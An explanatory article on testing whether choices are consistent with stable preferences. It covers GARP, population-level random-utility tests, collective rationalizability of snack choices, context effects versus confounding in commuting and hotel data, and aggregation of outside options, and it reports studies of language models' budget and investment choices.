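Researchers have given the same test to chatbots, which can easily answer large numbers of budget questions. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and others asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But each question involved only two goods and there were relatively few budgets, and Andrews suggests that tests with more of both might reveal more violations.

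*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) checked the power of its test by simulating 100 agents that each made 25 decisions at random. These agents scored significantly lower than all four language models in the study, so easy budgets alone do not explain the models' scores. Llama scored below human subjects on choices about risk, while Qwen scored above them on choices about sharing.

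A good score may apply only to the prompt that produced it. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also warns that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. Andrews recommends fixing one role and testing for consistency within it. Otherwise the data may in effect combine choices from several different choosers.

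Consistency is also no evidence that a model's preferences match its users'. A model that spent every budget entirely on apples would satisfy GARP, whatever its users preferred.

### When different people face each budget

Household surveys often interview new people each year, so an analyst can't check whether a household contradicts itself. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye (2016) instead test whether a population of consistent people could have produced the overall pattern of choices. Each person may rank the options differently, and the test does not restrict those rankings.

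Take the two weekly budgets again, but suppose different shoppers face each one. Let $\pi_1$ be the share in week 1 who buy fewer than 4 apples, and $\pi_2$ the share in week 2 who buy fewer than 4 loaves. A consistent person could belong to one of these groups or neither, but would never do both. So if the same mix of people faces both budgets,

$$\pi_1 + \pi_2 \le 1.$$

Shares of 60% and 55% would fail the test, because at least 15% of people would have to contradict themselves. With only two budgets, any shares that satisfy the inequality could come from a population in which everyone chooses consistently.

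With more budgets, Kitamura and Stoye cut each budget line wherever another one crosses it. They call the pieces patches. Two purchases on the same patch reveal the same preferences, so the analyst only needs the share of people on each patch. A person's behaviour is then a list of patches, one per budget, and only some lists satisfy GARP. In the example, each budget has two patches, and three of the four possible lists are consistent. If each column of a table $A$ describes one consistent list, the observed shares $\pi$ pass if

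$$\pi = A\nu \quad \text{for some } \nu \ge 0,$$

where $\nu$ gives the share of the population that follows each list. The statistical test asks whether the distance between the observed shares and the nearest passing shares is too large to be chance.

Kitamura and Stoye applied this to British household spending on five groups of goods. No population of consistent people fits the estimated shares exactly, but the mismatch was not statistically significant. This is weaker support for consistency than a pass on individual data would be. For example, with the two budgets above, shoppers who spend at random have $\pi_1 = \pi_2 = 1/3$, so they easily pass as a population. Following each shopper for both weeks would show that one in nine violates GARP.

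The test also requires tastes to be unrelated to the budget. Households with unusual tastes may choose to spend more in total, which could make a population of consistent people fail the test. Kitamura and Stoye include a correction for this.

### Different tastes or difficult comparisons

Paired comparisons allow a similar test. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Clithero in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If everyone had the same values and followed a logit model, KitKat would beat Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time. The same is true of any model in which the choice depends only on where the two options lie on a single scale of value.

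One explanation is that people find a chocolate bar harder to compare with a fruit snack than with another chocolate, so their choices between the two are closer to random. Xing's model, in which people notice only part of a difference, works in a similar way. The other explanation is that tastes differ. Si shows that four groups of people who never choose at random would produce the same percentages:

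| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si calls choice shares collectively rationalizable if they could be the average of people who each follow the single-scale model with their own values. For three options, the condition is

$$1 \le \Pr(A \succ B) + \Pr(B \succ C) + \Pr(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

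In the loop from A to B to C and back to A, anyone with a fixed ranking prefers the earlier option in one or two of the three steps. The average across people equals the sum of the three choice rates, so that sum must lie between 1 and 2. People who choose with some randomness around their own values stay within the same limits. For the three snacks, the sum is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39, or 1.81. If A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 90% of the time and A beat C only 60% of the time, the sum would be 2.2, and no mixture of tastes could explain it. With four or five options, checking every loop of three is enough.

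When Si treated everyone as one chooser, 41.8% of the 680 possible triples of snacks violated the single-scale model. Some of these violations are probably due to chance, because with 31 people a single choice changes a percentage by 3 points. No set of three, four or five snacks violated the collective version.

A flexible enough model will fit anything, so Si also calculated how often each model would fit choice shares drawn at random. The collective model fits 67% of them for triples and 4.8% for sets of five, while the model with difficult comparisons fits 75% and 11.7%. The collective model, which allows for different tastes, is therefore stricter, yet it explained more of the snack data. But it always fits shares close to 50%, so a population that chose at random would pass this test too.

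The snack experiment gave separate evidence that participants' tastes really differed. Participants also compared each snack with one reference candy ten times. For both Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 people gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of them always put Fruit Snacks above the reference and M&M's below it, and six always did the reverse.

Si found a similar result in 192,000 judgements of which of two distorted images looked more like the original. About 30% of triples violated the single-scale model, while 0.1% violated the collective model. To check whether the remaining violations were due to chance, Si used half of the data to find suspicious sets of images and the other half to test them. The test rejected the collective model for 66 of 174,720 sets of five images.

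In simulations with three options, the test wrongly rejected a population on the edge of the allowed region about 5% of the time, as intended. When each of the three shares was 2 percentage points beyond the limit, the test detected the violation 83% of the time with 500 people who made ten choices each, and 32% of the time with 100 people. A small sample can therefore pass the test even when there are modest context effects.

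Si assumes, as Kitamura and Stoye do before their correction, that people's tastes are unrelated to the options they face. This was true in the snack experiment because everyone faced every pair. Si notes that it may be false outside the laboratory, where price-sensitive shoppers may seek out discount stores.

### More driving when cycling is possible

The San Francisco survey of trips to work fails a test of this kind. Tomlinson and colleagues compared two groups of commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport. Among the 1,661 who had no other option, 72% drove alone. Among the 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million samples. The shopping trips in the companion survey contain a similar violation ($p = 0.005$).

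The rise in driving violates regularity, so no mixed logit can explain it if both groups had the same mix of tastes. Either having the option to cycle made driving more attractive, or the groups were different. They did differ in distance from work, because under the survey's rules the people who could cycle but not walk lived between 4 and 12 miles away and the others lived at least 12 miles away.

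To choose between these explanations, Tomlinson and colleagues used likelihood-ratio tests. Such a test compares a model with a larger version of itself. If the extra parameters are useless, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter, so each useless parameter adds about half a point on average. Tomlinson and colleagues added covariates and context effects in both orders:

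| Gain in log-likelihood from | Trips to work | Shopping trips | Expedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates, added to a plain logit | 883 | 343 | 1,218 |
| Context effects, added to a plain logit | 85 | 96 | 2,345 |
| Covariates, added after context effects | 819 | 276 | 1,167 |
| Context effects, added after covariates | 20 ($p = 0.08$) | 29 ($p = 0.36$) | 2,294 |

Every gain without a $p$-value in the table is highly significant. For the trips, the context-effect model has a separate number for how each way to travel affects the value of each other way. Six ways to travel require 30 numbers, which would improve the fit by about 15 even without context effects. The gain of 20 after adding covariates is only slightly larger. The gain for shopping trips is larger still but less significant, because shopping trips have more ways to travel and so more numbers to fit.

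Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that confounding is the more likely explanation for the San Francisco data. People differ in ways that the covariates capture, and when the covariates are left out, the option sets serve as a proxy for those differences. It is also hard to see why being able to cycle would make someone more inclined to drive.

The test does not rule out context effects. The gain in the trips to work was 20, and a gain of 22 would have been significant at the 5% level. Even if context effects were strong enough to produce an average gain of 20, a test of this size would detect them well under half the time.

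The covariates may also hide a real context effect. Facts that shape which options a person has, such as distance and car ownership, can partly stand in for any effect of the options themselves. If having a bicycle available really did make driving more attractive, a model with these covariates could attribute the extra driving to living closer to work. Because the covariates contain more information than the option sets do, we would expect including them to remove most of the gain from modeling context effects, whether or not those effects are real.

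On Expedia, context effects remain strong after controlling for covariates. The effects may be real, or the search details may leave out too much of what people want from a hotel. A wrong formula for value could also produce this result. In the Expedia model, each extra dollar matters equally at any price. If people care more about the difference between $100 and $110 than about the difference between $400 and $410, the price weight will look smaller in lists of expensive hotels. Adding context effects will then improve the model's fit, even if every guest has stable preferences and the site shows its lists at random. An analyst can check for this by allowing a nonlinear price effect before adding context effects.

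### Why choices alone cannot settle the question

In general, no statistical test can separate context effects from confounding without information about the choosers, because differences in who chooses from each set can reproduce any choice shares. Tomlinson and colleagues also show that two popular context-effect models can be derived from confounding alone.

Start with a multinomial logit, in which facts about the chooser change the value of each option. Suppose the analyst has no such facts, but knows that the option sets depend on the chooser. Then "was offered a fish" can serve as a fact about a pet shop visitor. If the analyst uses one such fact for every item, the value of option $i$ becomes

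$$v_i(C) = \sum_{j \in C} \gamma_{ij},$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount added to the value of $i$ for someone who was offered $j$. Apart from the term for $i$ itself, this is exactly the model used for the San Francisco trips, in which each option raises or lowers the value of the others. In the pet shop data, the log odds of a dog over a cat rise by 0.85 when a fish is on offer. One analyst may call 0.85 the effect of the fish on visitors, and another may call it the difference between visitors who see a fish and visitors who don't. Their models have the same parameters, predictions and likelihood, so collecting more of the same data would not settle the disagreement.

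The Expedia model lets the weight on each feature change with the average features of the list. Tomlinson and colleagues derive it from a simple recommender. In a version with one feature, each hotel has a luxury score $y$, and each guest has a taste for luxury $x$, so a hotel is worth $xy$ to that guest. Tastes follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. For each guest, the site draws $k$ hotels from a bell curve centred on the guest's own taste, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average taste among guests who see a list with mean luxury $\bar y$ is then

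$$A\bar y + (1 - A)\mu, \qquad A = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2/k}.$$

If tastes have a variance of 1 and the site's draws have a variance of 4, $A$ is 0.5 for lists of 4 hotels and 0.75 for lists of 12. An analyst comparing lists of 12 would find that the weight on luxury rises by 0.75 for each one-point increase in a list's average luxury. That looks like a strong context effect, although no guest's taste changes. Longer lists produce a larger false effect because they are better evidence of what the site knew about the guest. The match with the context-effect model is approximate because the derivation replaces the guests who see a list with one guest of average taste.

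### Randomised option sets

Random assignment makes the options shown independent of who is choosing. If the pet shop tossed a coin for each visitor to decide whether to show the fish, cat people and dog people would be equally common in both groups, apart from chance. Any difference in the dog's share beyond chance would then come from showing the fish. With about 340 visitors in each group, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 62.5% to 72.5%.

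Even with random sets, a mixture of tastes can change the odds between two options, as in the red bus example. Showing the same people several random sets lets the analyst see whether each person's odds change.

Researchers can't randomly assign commuters a distance to work, but they can ask people in a survey how they would travel given a randomly varied list of options. People may not do what they say, however. A city could also lend bicycles to randomly chosen commuters and record how they travel.

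Language models are much easier to test this way, because researchers can give the same model any option set they like. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. They then added a third investment that was worse than both of the others on both counts, and measured how much this changed the odds between the original two. If $D$ is the change in the log odds, their index is

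$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

which equals 1 when the odds stay the same. The models' average scores ranged from 0.92 for a small version of Llama 3.1 down to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.92 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 to a factor of about 15.

Neither confounding nor a mixture of choosers can explain these changes, since the same model faced both sets. Sampling error played no part for seven of the models, because Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores that determine the choice probabilities. Yet every model favoured the better investment when one beat the other on both return and risk, and most models' pairwise rankings were almost free of cycles. The useless third option mainly changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another, which affects its choice only when the two are nearly tied.

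The odds may change because of the prompt's layout rather than the third investment itself. Many of the models strongly favoured one position in the list when both investments were identical, and those with the strongest position bias tended to change their odds most when a third investment was added. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by swapping the order, but a list of three still differs from a list of two. An experiment that always listed three investments, and varied only how bad the third one was, would separate the two causes.

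The models in this test also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and others in which models broke the axioms of expected utility much less often when they reasoned more, so these models might do better if they could reason before choosing.

### Options that stand for several things

A test can also fail because an option on the analyst's list stands for a group of options. Studies of breakfast cereal, for example, often list the main brands and put everything else people eat for breakfast into one "outside option". *Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) studies what happens when the contents of such a group differ from place to place and the analyst cannot see them.

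Suppose everyone follows the same logit model, in which the exponential of an option's value is 3 for omelettes and 1 for corn flakes, muesli and pancakes. In one town, shops sell corn flakes but no muesli, and the only other breakfast is an omelette. People there choose corn flakes with probability 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. In another town, shops sell both cereals, and the only other breakfast is pancakes. People there choose corn flakes with probability 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or 33%. An analyst who records omelettes and pancakes as the same outside option will conclude that adding muesli made corn flakes more popular. This apparent effect violates regularity, even though everyone has the same preferences and they don't depend on the option set.

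The same mistake can reverse the ranking of two brands. Suppose the exponential of value is 1.2 for brand X and 1 for brand Y, so people slightly prefer X. X competes only with omelettes and gets 29% of the market, while Y competes only with pancakes and gets 50%. A logit with a single outside option will rank Y higher. Liao and colleagues also found reversals in their simulations, where the true choices followed a logit model. The bias grew as the contents of the group depended more on which other options were available.

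Liao and colleagues prove that grouping is harmless if either of two conditions holds. The first is that nobody ranks a listed option between two members of the group. For example, if pancakes and omelettes are in the group, anyone who prefers corn flakes to pancakes also prefers them to omelettes. The second is that the mix of things in the group does not depend on which listed options are available. If neither condition holds, only weaker tests remain. Adding the group to a set should still not raise the share of any single listed option, and choices from sets without a group should still satisfy the usual conditions for a population with fixed rankings.

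The commuting data may have this problem too. "Driving alone" covers both an 8-mile drive and a 30-mile one, and "public transport" covers both a local bus and a long-distance train. Which of these a person faces, and whether cycling counts as an option, depends on how far away they work. So even if near and distant commuters had identical tastes, driving could be more common when cycling is possible, because the drive is shorter or the available public transport is worse. Recording the cost and duration of each person's trip would let an analyst test this explanation directly.
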